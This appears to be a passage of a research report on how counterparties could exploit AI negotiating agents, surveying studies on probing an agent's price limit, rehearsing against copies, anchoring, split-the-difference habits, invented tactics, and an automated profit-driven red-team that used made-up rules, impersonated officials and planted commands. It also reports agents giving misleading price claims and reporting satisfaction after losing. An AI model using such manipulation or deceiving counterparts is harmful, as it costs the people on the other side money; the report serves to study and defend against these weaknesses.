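The price limit is easier to ask about, because both sides expect to discuss price. Suppose another bakery will pay at most $18,600 for the same oven, and the dealer knows only that the limit lies between $16,000 and $20,000. The dealer asks whether $18,000 would be possible, without committing to sell at that price. A truthful delegate says yes, which leaves a range $2,000 wide. The dealer then asks about $19,000 (no), $18,500 (yes), $18,750 (no) and $18,625 (no), so the limit lies between $18,500 and $18,625. Each answer halves the range, so *n* answers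 narrow a range of width *W* to *W*/2ⁿ, and five narrow $4,000 to $125. If the dealer now holds out for $18,500, the bakery gets $100 of the $2,600 that the two sides had to share.

The delegate can also learn from the dealer's questions, because a dealer who asks about $18,000 is probably willing to sell at that price. The delegate may not answer truthfully, but if it shades its answers in a regular way, the dealer can correct for that by giving copies of the model various limits offline and recording which prices they turn down. Suppose the copies turn down anything above 95% of their limit. Five questions will then place the live delegate's cutoff between $17,625 and $17,750, which puts its real limit between about $18,550 and $18,680.

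Random errors do more damage. If each answer has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, all five are right only about a third of the time. A dealer with copies of the delegate can average out these errors by starting a new conversation for each attempt. A live delegate that has already rejected $18,750 will probably reject it again, even if the first rejection was an error.

The dealer may be able to infer the delegate's limit without asking anything. Suppose it knows from rehearsals that each new offer from the model covers 20% of the remaining distance to its limit. If the live delegate offers $17,000 and then $17,600, the step of $600 is 20% of $3,000, so the limit is $20,000. If the true rate were 30%, the same two offers would imply a limit of only $19,000, and a dealer who held out for $20,000 would lose the sale. The simulated counterparts in TERMS-Bench concede by a rule of this kind,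 with some noise and at a rate that depends on their urgency and temperament, but a language model may be less regular.

### What live agents give away

Some agents disclose their limits. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell 50 real products (cars, electronics and real estate), with every model facing every other. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. The researchers set the budget at five levels, from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price. They told the buyer to get the lowest possible price and not to reveal its budget unless necessary.

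Many buyers revealed their budget anyway when a seller asked early in the conversation. Sellers then set their price at that amount, even if it was above the retail price, and buyers accepted without objecting. Zhu and colleagues base this on sample conversations they read and don't report how often it happened, so we know that asking can work but not how reliably.

Buyers also bargained less hard when they had more to spend. With a budget at or above the retail price, they tended to accept the first offer they could afford. Average discounts shrank as budgets grew, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the largest and smallest budgets. Part of that gap arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to stay within it. Still, if a delegate accepts anything affordable, the dealer would not need to find out its limit first. The dealer could open at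 $21,000 and come down in steps of $125, and the bakery's delegate would accept as soon as the price reached $20,000.

The more recent models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were less forthcoming. In some of their grocery negotiations, one agent knew both sides' reservation prices and the other knew only its own. An AI judge that saw the true prices scored the informed agent's honesty about its own price from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest), with 1 for claims that were misleading but technically true. Average scores ranged from 1.01 to 1.26. In one conversation, a seller who could have accepted $1.29 described $1.95 as a fair price.

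A human dealer would expect this and discount it, but an AI counterparty might not. The uninformed agents scored between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, on a scale where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. The informed agents didn't have to rely on anyone's answers, but still got only 28% to 42% of the gains from trade.

It is too early to conclude that newer models have become discreet, because the two experiments differed in what they measured and in their prompts and products. Zhu and colleagues looked at whether buyers would name their budget, while Miceli-Barone and colleagues scored how truthfully agents talked about their price limits.

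Agents also reveal information through their offers, but language models seem poor at interpreting it. In TERMS-Bench, each model estimated its counterpart's hidden reservation price, urgency and temperament as the talks went on. Over ten rounds, the frontier models' estimates became no more accurate, and some became less accurate. All 13 models earned less from counterparts whose messages contained honest clues to their temperament than from similar counterparts whose messages contained none. Zhang and colleagues think the models overreacted to tone, conceding too much when a message was warm.

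Zhang and colleagues showed that better inference was possible by using the rules of the simulation to calculate exactly what a perfect reasoner would believe after each round. Giving the models these beliefs improved their results only a little, so they also had trouble using the information once they had it. A dealer who has rehearsed against copies knows something like the rules the live delegate follows, so ordinary statistical software might make the inferences that the language models failed to make. That is a conjecture, and real delegates will be less orderly than simulated ones.

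### What raises the cost

None of these experiments measured the cost of a full campaign against a deployed agent, which would include identifying the model, rehearsing against copies, and questioning the agent itself. The $1,000 bill is a guide only to the cost of the rehearsals.

The biggest unknown is probably the prompt. A company that sells negotiating agents to bakeries will add its own instructions, which the dealer can't see, and the owner then adds hers. Since *Agentic Interactions* found that outcomes varied with who had written the instructions, a habit seen under the dealer's invented prompt may disappear under the real one. The dealer can guard against this by rehearsing with many prompts and relying only on habits that appear under most of them. Twenty runs with each of 20 prompts would cost roughly $310 at the price of the grocery negotiations. But if the hidden instructions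 tell the delegate always to raise repairs, rehearsing without them won't reveal that habit.

Model updates can also make what the dealer has learned obsolete. In Affonso's games, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50% of the time and GPT-5 Mini only 6%. Cooperation rose in Google's Flash models, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. Repeating the rehearsals after each update is cheap, but the dealer has to notice the update.

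A marketplace could also limit how long a counterparty may question an agent. Buron and colleagues simulated a cap of 500 messages, which had little effect by itself. It lowered the payoff of curious agents by about 10% against ordinary bargainers and raised it by about as much against bargainers trying to protect their own information. That cap is too high to stop a dealer that needs only five answers. A much tighter one might, but it would also leave honest bargainers less room to reach a deal. Neither cap would affect the rehearsals, which the dealer runs on its own account before the bakery's delegate sends any messages.

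## How can offers be framed to trigger an agent's accommodating habits?

The dealer can learn how the bakery's delegate tends to respond to offers by rehearsing against copies of it, and can then choose its own offers to suit. It can decide whether to open at $20,000 or $24,000, whether to set a deadline, and whether to give a reason for refusing to go lower. These choices don't change what the oven is worth to either side, so they help the dealer only if the delegate reacts to them.

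Researchers have tested several such reactions in language models. Nearly all the tests concern a price or the division of a fixed sum, so applying the results to a repair clause takes some inference.

### Opening with an extreme number

An anchor is an opening number that shifts later offers toward it. A dealer who asks $24,000 for an oven may not expect to get that much, but $19,500 will then look like a large concession.

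Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, ran a controlled test of anchoring on 161 items from a collection of online bargaining conversations. Two copies of a model negotiated the price of each item twice in each of three conditions. In the baseline, neither side had instructions about anchoring. In the second, the seller was told to open above its target price. In the third, the buyer was also warned about this tactic.

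High openings made buyers pay more with all four models. The average increase ranged from about 26% of the gap between the two sides' target prices (GPT-4o) to about 44% (Llama 3). In one example, an apartment seller had a target of $2,550 and the buyer had a target of $1,530. Without the tactic, the seller opened at $2,550 and they settled at $2,150. When the seller opened $200 higher, at $2,750, they settled $300 higher, at $2,450.

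Warned buyers did better, but they still paid more than in the baseline, by about 22% of the gap for GPT-4o and 31% for Llama 3. Takenami and colleagues also tested reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Without a warning, OpenAI's o1 lost about as much to the tactic as GPT-4o did. A warning halved o1's loss and eliminated the average loss of QwQ, another reasoning model. All of these models are now old. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the first number from the instruction's other effects on the seller, since a seller told to open high may also concede more slowly.

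After each negotiation, the agents filled in a satisfaction survey. In 32 of 50 GPT-4o negotiations that Takenami and colleagues examined closely, the buyer reported more satisfaction after the high opening than in the baseline, even though it had paid more. They suggest that getting the seller to come down from a high price looked like a success. So if a bakery owner's agent reports that it talked the dealer down by $4,000, that doesn't necessarily mean she got a good price.

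Newer models seem to follow anchors too, though the evidence is less direct. Tests on NegotiationArena, a platform that Federico Bianchi and colleagues introduced in 2024, had found strong anchoring in earlier models. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with models available in late 2025. In 100 games in which a model bargained against itself, the correlation between the seller's opening price and the final price was about 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A correlation of 1 would mean that the final price rose in a straight line with the opening price. But the sellers picked their own opening prices, so whatever made a seller open high may also have made it hold out for more later.

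*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the opening offer for a camera. The final price was generally higher when the seller started at $550 instead of $520, and lowest when the buyer made the first offer. Cosentino and colleagues likewise concluded that opening anchors largely determined the final agreements in the ten-term car negotiations.

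A counterparty can also benefit from letting the agent make the first offer. The sellers in Ríos and colleagues' games had costs between 20 and 40, but many opened at 50 whatever their cost. Buyers valued the item at between 60 and 80, so 50 is halfway between the average cost and the average value. A buyer that waited for such an opening could start bargaining from roughly an even split.

Not every study found that anchors sway models. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, a Microsoft study (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), reports that models facing anchors held their price, recognized the tactic in their reasoning, or made counteroffers without conceding. However, the study counted a seller as vulnerable only if it sold at a loss, and an anchor can cost a seller most of its profit without causing a loss.

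### Meeting halfway

An agent that always meets halfway is very easy to anchor. Suppose the bakery will pay up to $20,000 and the dealer would accept as little as $16,000. The bakery's delegate opens at $16,000, then offers the midpoint between the two opening prices. If the dealer opens at $20,000, they settle at $18,000 and each side gains $2,000. If the dealer opens at $24,000, they settle at $20,000 and the dealer gains the whole $4,000.

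Each extra dollar in the dealer's opening adds 50 cents to the price until the midpoint reaches the delegate's limit. If the delegate opens at *b* and its limit is *L*, the dealer's best opening is 2*L* − *b*. If the dealer opened at $25,000, the midpoint would be $20,500, which the delegate can't accept, so the dealer has to know the limit or be willing to come down.

A delegate that offers to split the remaining difference again after every refusal is even easier to exploit, because the dealer doesn't need an extreme opening. The dealer can ask for $20,000 and stay there while the delegate offers $18,000, $19,000, $19,500 and $19,750. After *n* offers, the gap has shrunk from $4,000 to $4,000/2ⁿ.

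Meeting halfway seems fair because the midpoint between the two sides' true limits would divide the gains equally. But the delegate can't see the dealer's limit, so it uses the midpoint between two offers, one of which the dealer chose. It could protect itself by answering $24,000 with $12,000, which puts the midpoint back at $18,000, but it would need its own estimate of a fair price to do that.

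It isn't clear how many models behave this way. In one conversation in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 first demanded 18 points, then moved through splits of 8 and 15, 9 and 14, and finally 10 and 13. A counterparty would hope for this pattern, but one conversation doesn't show how common it is.

*LLM Rationalis?* also compared its four small models with people and found something close to the opposite. The seller of a house would take no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The median price among people was $230,000, the midpoint. When the models negotiated in ordinary language, the medians were $225,000 for GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini, $226,300 for o4-mini and $228,500 for GPT-4.1-nano. Sellers running on three of the models often disclosed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. A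 buyer who expected these sellers to hold out for the midpoint would have paid more than necessary.

The study also measured how each side's offers moved over time, by fitting the curve

*y*(*x*) = *d* + *b* tanh(*ax* − *c*),

where *x* is the round and *y* the offer. The study calls *d* the anchor, although it is the center of the fitted curve and need not equal the first offer. The other parameters describe how far the offers move (*b*), how fast (*a*) and when (*c*). The median anchor was $230,500 for human buyers and $225,000 for buyers running on every one of the four models.

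A second measure, the rigidity index, is 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*) for a negotiation of *T* rounds. It is close to 1 when a side makes its concessions in one short burst, and close to 0 when it concedes steadily throughout. Human buyers scored 0.64 and GPT-4.1-mini 0.008. GPT-4.1-mini's buyers conceded steadily but very little, and typically got the house at the lowest price the seller could take because the sellers gave way. This makes it hard to accept the study's interpretation of the low score as a sign of over-compliance.

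The buyers' anchor may not have come from training. At least some of their prompts named $225,000 as the target price, which was also the seller's minimum. A buyer that sticks to that number may be following its instructions, and a dealer couldn't expect the same model to behave that way for a bakery owner who wrote different instructions.

Larger models don't share a single rule for dividing the gains either. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from three companies. A buyer with private information about demand negotiated with a seller over a quantity and a total payment. When each model bargained against itself, buyers got an average of 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. A dealer would therefore have to rehearse against a particular model to confirm that it meets halfway.

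A conciliatory style need not reduce an agent's earnings if nobody exploits it. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people tended to look for fair exchanges, whereas language models made concessions to win acceptance. Agents built on GPT-4o could still earn as much as people did. The study argues that agents that concede too readily invite exploitation, but its earnings figures alone would not have revealed this problem.

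The habit could matter for repairs as well as for price. In the earlier example with the less reliable oven, a clause requiring the dealer to pay for repairs cost it $1,000 in expectation. Suppose the dealer instead proposes that the bakery pay for everything, and the delegate counters by offering to split the bills equally. The dealer's expected cost falls to $500. The dealer would save the same amount by leaving repairs out of the contract if the delegate later split the bill, but it would risk the delegate insisting on full payment and a penalty. If the delegate rejects the extreme clause, the dealer can still agree to pay in full. Proposing such a clause may therefore be a safer way to exploit the delegate than saying nothing about repairs, although this conclusion comes from the example, not an experiment.

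### Preferring any deal to no deal

Some agents may treat reaching an agreement as a success in itself. A dealer could exploit that by presenting a poor offer as final, or by making refusal look like failure. An agent with this habit would accept the first oven at $19,900 without repair cover, even though its owner would be better off with no deal.

A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a model has this habit. Liang and Xu's agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations, but both sides could usually gain from one. Zhang and colleagues therefore included some price negotiations in which the seller's minimum was above the buyer's maximum. Any agreement in those cases is a mistake, so they better test whether an agent walks away when it should.

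The money-losing contracts in Liang and Xu's experiment are more worrying. Models in the weakest of three tiers accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% in the middle tier and none in the flagship tier. Liang and Xu left out the controls a company would normally add, such as a check that a contract is profitable, to see what the models would do without them.

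Eagerness to agree is only one explanation for these losses. The agents had to calculate profit from a quantity, a payment and uncertain demand, so a weak model might accept a bad contract because it miscalculated. The flagship models also don't appear to have rushed to close, since they took an average of 3.25 rounds to reach agreement, compared with 2.75 for the weakest models. The cause affects which tactic works for a counterparty, because a take-it-or-leave-it offer exploits an agent's reluctance to lose a deal, while a complicated contract exploits poor calculation.

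*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICLR, tested language models for such weaknesses in auctions, markets and public goods games simple enough to calculate the equilibrium exactly. It found that the models conceded too much, gave way to anchors and pressure, and often reached inefficient outcomes. The inefficiency suggests that some of what the agents lost did not go to their opponents.

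Departing from equilibrium isn't always a mistake, since two generous players can both do well. The study also tested the models against rational and adversarial opponents, who are closer to what a bakery would face if its dealer had practiced beforehand.

### Claims the agent can't check

A dealer may say that the manufacturer forbids it to sell the oven for less than $19,000. If that is true, the delegate has to pay at least $19,000 or buy elsewhere. The delegate usually can't check the claim, and in the grocery negotiations described earlier, agents tended to trust what their counterparties told them.

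The dealer doesn't have to lie. It could sign an agreement that prevents it from selling below $19,000, much as Schelling's buyer committed himself with a bet. It could also bluff about its own position by inventing the restriction. Opening at $24,000 or refusing to move involves no false claim.

A dealer that forges a marketplace notice requiring the delegate to accept is lying about the rules and about who sent the notice, which is different from framing an offer. A marketplace can expose that lie by publishing its rules and authenticating its messages, but it can't stop a delegate from meeting an honest opening offer halfway. The experiments described so far mainly concern anchors and concessions, and none involve forged rules. Two other studies report larger losses, but they mix ordinary bargaining with deception.

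Huang and colleagues looked for tactics that people would be unlikely to think of. They gave a language model about 2,500 Wikipedia articles, on subjects from negotiation to ancient trade routes, and had it turn each one into roughly a dozen bargaining tactics, for a total of around 30,000. These included appeals to fictional treaties, imaginary emergencies and payment software that supposedly couldn't go above a certain price.

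They then tested the tactics in a small coffee-bean market. The seller had ten beans and valued each at $4, while the buyer valued each at $8 and had $30 to spend. A price between $4 and $8 per bean would leave both better off. The two sides had five turns to agree on a price. When GPT-5 played both sides 1,000 times without special tactics, every result fell within that range.

With the tactics, GPT-5 buyers got some sellers to accept less than $4. Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of interactions, GPT-5 in 0.5%, and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that models learned from their training data to handle familiar tactics but have no ready response to strange ones, so they go along with the story. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

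Huang and colleagues do not report how often Qwen3-4B sells at a loss when nobody is using a tactic, so its figure lacks a baseline. Liang and Xu's weakest models accepted money-losing contracts about as often without any trickery. Their contracts were more complicated, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but their results show that a small model can lose money without being deceived.

For the stronger models, the average may understate the danger because it reflects a random choice among 30,000 tactics, whereas a dealer would test tactics on copies of the model and keep those that worked. Testing helps the dealer only if some tactics succeed repeatedly, and an overall loss rate of 0.5% doesn't show whether a few tactics work reliably or all of them work occasionally by chance.

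### An opponent that learns from profit alone

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) automated the kind of search a dealer might make. GPT-5.2 played the opponent against each of six target models, including another copy of itself. In each of five rounds, a program wrote variations on the opponent's prompt, ran them against the target and kept the highest-earning ones, up to a maximum of four. The opponent had no list of attacks to try and no judge to comment on its messages.

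There were four games. In ultimatum bargaining, the players divided 100 points but each had a cost of 30, which left 40 points to gain. In bilateral trade, a buyer valued a service at 80, and providing it cost the seller 40. In the auction, two bidders each valued an item at 30, and the higher bidder paid its own bid. In the public project game, the players could fund a project that cost 100 and was worth 70 to each of them. Each average below comes from 20 games, and the ranges cover the six targets.

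| Game | Opponent's average profit before the search | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum bargaining | 20.3 to 22.0 | 39.1 to 65.0 |
| Bilateral trade | 17.9 to 29.1 | 36.8 to 60.3 |
| Auction | 4.5 to 14.5 | 16.8 to 29.2 |
| Public project | 14.5 to 21.0 | 30.0 to 70.0 |

Except in the auction, the two sides could gain only 40 points between them, so any deal that earned the opponent more than 40 left the target worse off than refusing. In ultimatum bargaining, five of the six targets gave their opponents more than 40 points on average. GPT-OSS-120B did worst, losing 25 points per game when it could have refused and scored zero.

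GPT-5.2 averaged −13.1 points, so it was less safe than its opponent's average of only 39.1 suggests. The two averages add up to 26 points, which is what 13 deals in 20 games would produce. If both averages describe the same games, GPT-5.2 walked away from seven of them and lost an average of about 20 points in the other 13. It sometimes recognized a bad deal, but not consistently.

These losses don't isolate the effect of anchoring or of meeting halfway. Wang and colleagues sorted the opponent's messages across the four games into 21 types of tactic. By a rough count, seven are ordinary bargaining, such as opening low, asking for the other side's lowest price, making small concessions or proposing an even split. Two more rely on false claims about the opponent's own limits or intentions. The other 12 involve made-up rules, impersonated officials or planted commands.

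Wang and colleagues emphasize that the opponent relied mainly on negotiation-style tactics rather than prompt injection. But their description includes invented procedures, which a marketplace operator would probably regard as fraud. They also don't report how much profit each type of tactic earned. Ordinary bargaining was most prominent in bilateral trade, where it accounted for four of the six types of tactic. Even there, the average losses of five target models can't be attributed to ordinary bargaining, because the opponent also impersonated officials and planted commands.

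They then tried to repair the targets without retraining them. They collected the games with the worst results and had each target model summarize its recurring mistakes in a few short notes. They added those notes to the start of the model's prompt and had it play the same opponent again.

This prompt hardening stopped the average losses in ultimatum bargaining. GPT-OSS-120B went from losing 25 points per game to gaining 7, and GPT-5.2 from losing 13.1 to gaining 9.3. MiniMax-M2.5 had the smallest average gain after hardening, at 1.55. Average results also became positive in bilateral trade and the public project game. In the auction, the opponent no longer made a profit of 25 or more in any game.

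The hardened agents still did much worse than they would have against an ordinary opponent. An even split in ultimatum bargaining would have given each side 20 points, and the opponents were earning close to that before the search. None of the hardened agents averaged half as much. They may have accepted poor deals or rejected so many offers that they often ended with nothing, but the averages don't show which.

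The main test also used an opponent that had prepared for the old prompt, but a dealer could rehearse again with the new one. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that hardened agents usually held up against a retrained opponent, though a minority needed more rounds of attack and repair. Huang and colleagues warn that people who write defensive rules will miss manipulations they can't imagine. Notes drawn from successful attacks depend less on the writer's imagination, but they can cover only the mistakes that the search provoked.

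## Do the losses come from predictability or from weaker bargaining?

GPT-OSS-120B lost 25 points a game to an opponent that had practiced against it. The opponent may have learned that model's particular habits, or it may have learned tricks that work on most models, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The difference matters to a bakery owner whose delegate loses money. Concealing the delegate's habits helps only if the dealer was relying on them, and she needs a better delegate if hers bargains badly against everyone.

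### Changing only what the counterparty knows

An experimenter can separate the two causes by running the same delegate against a counterparty that knows its default and against one that doesn't. Let *W*(*d*, 1) be the principal's average gain when delegate *d* faces the informed counterparty, and *W*(*d*, 0) the average gain when it faces the uninformed one. Let *r* be a skilled delegate that serves as a reference. Then

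*W*(*r*, 0) − *W*(*d*, 1) = [*W*(*r*, 0) − *W*(*d*, 0)] + [*W*(*d*, 0) − *W*(*d*, 1)].

The left side is the principal's total shortfall. The first bracket is the loss from weaker bargaining, and the second is the loss from predictability.

Suppose a skilled delegate would gain the bakery $2,000 on an oven. The bakery's own delegate gains $1,700 from a dealer who knows nothing about its habits and $1,200 from one who knows them. The total shortfall is $800, of which $300 comes from weaker bargaining and $500 from predictability. People may disagree about how skilled the first delegate should be, but that affects only the $300 loss from weaker bargaining. Predictability can also help the bakery. A delegate that refuses to pay more than $16,100 does better when the dealer knows about that limit.

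If only the informed dealer reads that "this delegate splits repair bills", it also gets the idea of leaving repairs out, and it might profit from that idea alone. It would be fairer to tell both dealers that some delegates split repair bills and others insist on full payment, but tell only one of them which kind it faces. The experiment would then measure the value of a prediction as defined earlier, except that it would count the principal's loss instead of the dealer's gain.

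Everything else has to stay the same in both conditions: the delegate's model version, prompt, mandate and randomness setting, the oven, the reservation prices, the risk of a breakdown, the number of rounds and which side opens. The delegate mustn't find out which dealer it has met. The experimenter should follow each sale through to the repair bill, and count failed talks as a gain of zero instead of dropping them.

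The two dealers must also be equally good negotiators, which is hard to arrange if the informed dealer learned the default by practicing. The search in *Profit is the Red Team* could have improved the opponent's general skill as well as its knowledge of the target. To control for that, the uninformed dealer could practice for just as long against a different model. Any advantage the informed dealer still had would come from knowing this particular delegate.

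Even a careful experiment will produce different results for different habits. If a delegate raises its offer after every refusal, an uninformed dealer will notice within a few rounds and take most of what an informed dealer would have taken. Most of the loss will then count as weaker bargaining. Advance knowledge should matter more for a habit such as how the delegate settles a repair bill ten months later, because the dealer can't discover that during the sale. These are inferences from the definition, since nobody appears to have run the comparison for either kind of habit.

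### What a better model is worth

Most experiments change the delegate but not what the counterparty knows. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) did this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told the company's language model, Claude, what they wanted to buy and sell and on what terms. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and traded on the office messaging system without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees later exchanged the goods sold in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

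For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These gaps were about 13% and 12% of the average price, $20.05. Participants also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them. The gap looks larger in the unadjusted prices, which averaged $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus, but those averages mix different goods. Anthropic cautions that even the adjusted figures may overstate the advantage, because Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities.

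These gaps measure weaker bargaining. The agents had no description of Haiku's habits, so the experiment compares *W*(*d*, 0) for two delegates. It can't show how much more a buyer would have gained by studying Haiku first.

It also doesn't show that Opus would be safe from such a buyer, since a model can bargain well on average and still be easy to predict. In one of the all-Opus markets, an agent selling an old folding bike asked for about $75. The buyer's agent offered $55, the seller's agent proposed splitting the difference, and they settled at $65. That was much better than the $38 Haiku got for the same bike from the same person in another run. But a buyer who knew that the seller would split the difference could have offered $35 and paid $55. One exchange isn't enough to establish that Opus usually does this, but it shows how a seller could get a better price than a weaker model and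 still lose money to a buyer who knew its habits.

The participants' instructions on how to bargain made little difference to prices. Some had asked their agents to be friendly, and others to bargain hard and open with low bids. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for much higher prices in their interviews. After adjusting for that, Anthropic found a difference of about $1, which could be chance. Aggressive buyers paid $0.56 more than other buyers, which could also be chance.

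If instructions rarely change how an agent bargains, a dealer can rely on what it learned in rehearsals under an invented prompt. However, the evidence that instructions rarely matter is weaker than it looks. Participants chose their own instructions, and the reported *p*-value for buyers implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly $3.30 less to $4.50 more. Aggressive instructions could therefore have saved buyers as much as switching from Haiku to Opus did. Anthropic also acknowledges some tension with *Agentic Interactions*, which found that outcomes varied with who wrote the instructions.

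Participants with the weaker model didn't seem to notice that they had done worse. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 as the fair midpoint, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. A couple of dollars on a $20 item is easy to miss, and people might notice larger losses. Still, a bakery owner who buys one oven sees only one price, and she can't tell from it whether her delegate did badly, let alone whether the dealer had predicted its behavior.

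### When the agent doesn't know what its principal wants

An agent can also disappoint its principal without being weak or predictable. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books. The employees also ranked ten books themselves, so Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their tastes.

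After a five-minute chat, an agent ranked two of the ten books in the same order as its principal 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but it still attributes the market's shortcomings mostly to what the agents didn't know about the participants, and less to how the agents traded.

If an agent bargains skillfully but for the wrong book, it would look like a weak bargainer when judged only by the reader's satisfaction. The same could happen when an owner dreads repair bills but never tells her delegate. The informed-versus-uninformed comparison largely avoids this problem because the delegate knows equally little about her in both conditions, but the problem remains in a comparison between two delegates if one understands its principal better.

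Anthropic then re-ran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This agrees with the result from the earlier marketplace and is stronger evidence, because the experimenters changed the instructions themselves instead of relying on what participants happened to ask for. But instructions about how to trade are only part of a mandate. The missing information about readers' tastes suggests that a principal may gain more by telling her agent what she wants than by telling it to bargain hard.

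### A capable model can still give money away

So far, weaker bargaining has meant a less capable model. In their experiment on supply-chain contracts, Liang and Xu separated a model's general capability from its ability to keep a share of the profit. The seller could make a product for $30 a unit, the buyer could resell it for $60, and only the buyer knew whether average demand was 80 units or 40.

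Besides comparing models of different capability from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, they changed which model played which side and what the prompts contained.

| What changed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Capability, from the weakest tier to the flagship tier | The two sides together earned 98.9% of the highest possible profit instead of 91.0% |
| Which of two models from one provider, but of different capability, was the seller | The division of profit moved by about 17 percentage points |
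| Which of two flagship models from different providers was the seller | The division moved by 7 to 18 points |
| Whether GPT-5-mini could send messages along with its numerical offers | Buyers got 51.3% without messages and 41.9% with them |

Capability mattered most for how much profit there was to share, explaining about 66% of the variation in efficiency that the design produced. It predicted less well how models from different providers split the profit. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, achieved 98.7% of the possible joint profit when it bargained against itself, so it could handle the arithmetic of the contract. But when it sold to another provider's flagship, it kept only 27% of the profit, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 48% in the same role.

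By the definition above, Qwen3-Max's low share still counts as weaker bargaining. Its opponents had no profile of it and no chance to practice, so they profited from its softness without predicting it. But a counterparty could learn this habit, because the ranking of the three providers stayed the same when Liang and Xu restricted the agents to numerical offers or removed the cost of delay. A buyer that knew it was facing a Qwen seller might therefore get even more than these opponents did. The experiment didn't measure how much more, since none of its buyers had this information.

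Patience, which a principal can set in the prompt, had the biggest influence on the division. Each agent had a discount factor δ, and a profit π agreed in round τ was worth δ^(τ−1)π. With δ = 0.9, a deal in round three is worth 81% of the same deal in round one. With δ = 0.4, it is worth only 16%, so the agent has good reason to accept a worse offer now. Patience accounted for 90% of the variation in the division that the experiment's main factors explained. The other factors in that calculation were capability, the buyer's demand and who made the first offer, so the figure doesn't show whether patience mattered more than the choice of provider.

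Both agents always knew each other's patience, and the researchers leave uncertainty about patience to future work. Comparing these negotiations with ones in which the counterparty didn't know the delegate's patience would show how much an impatient principal loses when the other side knows she is in a hurry. It wouldn't measure the loss from a trained default, because the delegate would be prompted to be impatient.

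### An informed side that failed to profit

In their car negotiations, Cosentino and colleagues gave some sellers a list of the buyer's priorities. Those sellers earned slightly less than sellers without one.

A seller that used the list perfectly would have chosen the best contract for itself among those the buyer would barely accept, pushing the buyer's score from 0.65 down toward zero. Instead, buyers averaged 0.72. Part of that apparent gain may come from leaving failed talks out of the averages. The second car experiment's averages cover only completed deals, and the first experiment's probably do too. Negotiations failed 22% of the time when only the seller had the list, compared with 13% when neither side had it. If every failure counts as zero, giving the seller the list hardly changes the buyer's average (from 0.57 to 0.56) but lowers the seller's from 0.39 to 0.31. The evidence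 that the list failed to help sellers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped buyers.

The standard errors suggest that the researchers would have needed roughly 1,300 negotiations per condition, instead of 100, for an 80% chance of detecting a gain as small as the informed buyers' 0.016. They could therefore have missed a small benefit from information, but not a gain as large as a perfect strategist's.

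Although the informed agents mostly knew what the other side wanted, they tended to get even less for their concessions than the uninformed side did. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63% to 91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior got a price that differed by less than $1,000 on average from the price sellers got when they had their choice.

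As a buyer, the same model tended to hold back on the things it inferred the seller wanted. Training on helpful answers might produce a general habit of accommodating the other side, but that would have made the model generous in both roles. The habit may instead depend on the role, perhaps because the model learned from many examples of salespeople accommodating customers.

This experiment used a different Qwen model from the one in the supply-chain study, but Qwen sellers gave way to buyers in both, even though the goods and rules differed. That is modest evidence that the tendency carries over between settings, as it must if a counterparty is to rely on rehearsals. But the car scores don't measure shares of a common profit, and the buyers' advantage might partly reflect how the researchers set up the two roles.

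### Why preferences are not defaults

Even a clear result from the car negotiations would not have answered the main question, because the list described what a party wanted, not what its delegate would do by default. For example, a buyer may care most about the warranty but have a delegate that accepts any warranty clause the seller proposes.

A default is also easier to exploit than a preference. A seller who learns that the delegate accepts any warranty clause can write one that is bad for the buyer. If the seller learns instead that the buyer values the warranty, they still have to decide what to charge for it and what to demand in return.

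Evidence from simpler negotiations supports this. Cosentino and colleagues cite 2024 work by Yuan Deng and others, which found that language models did exploit an information advantage when only price was being negotiated. The difficulty may therefore lie in coordinating many concessions over many turns, which isn't needed to exploit a single default.

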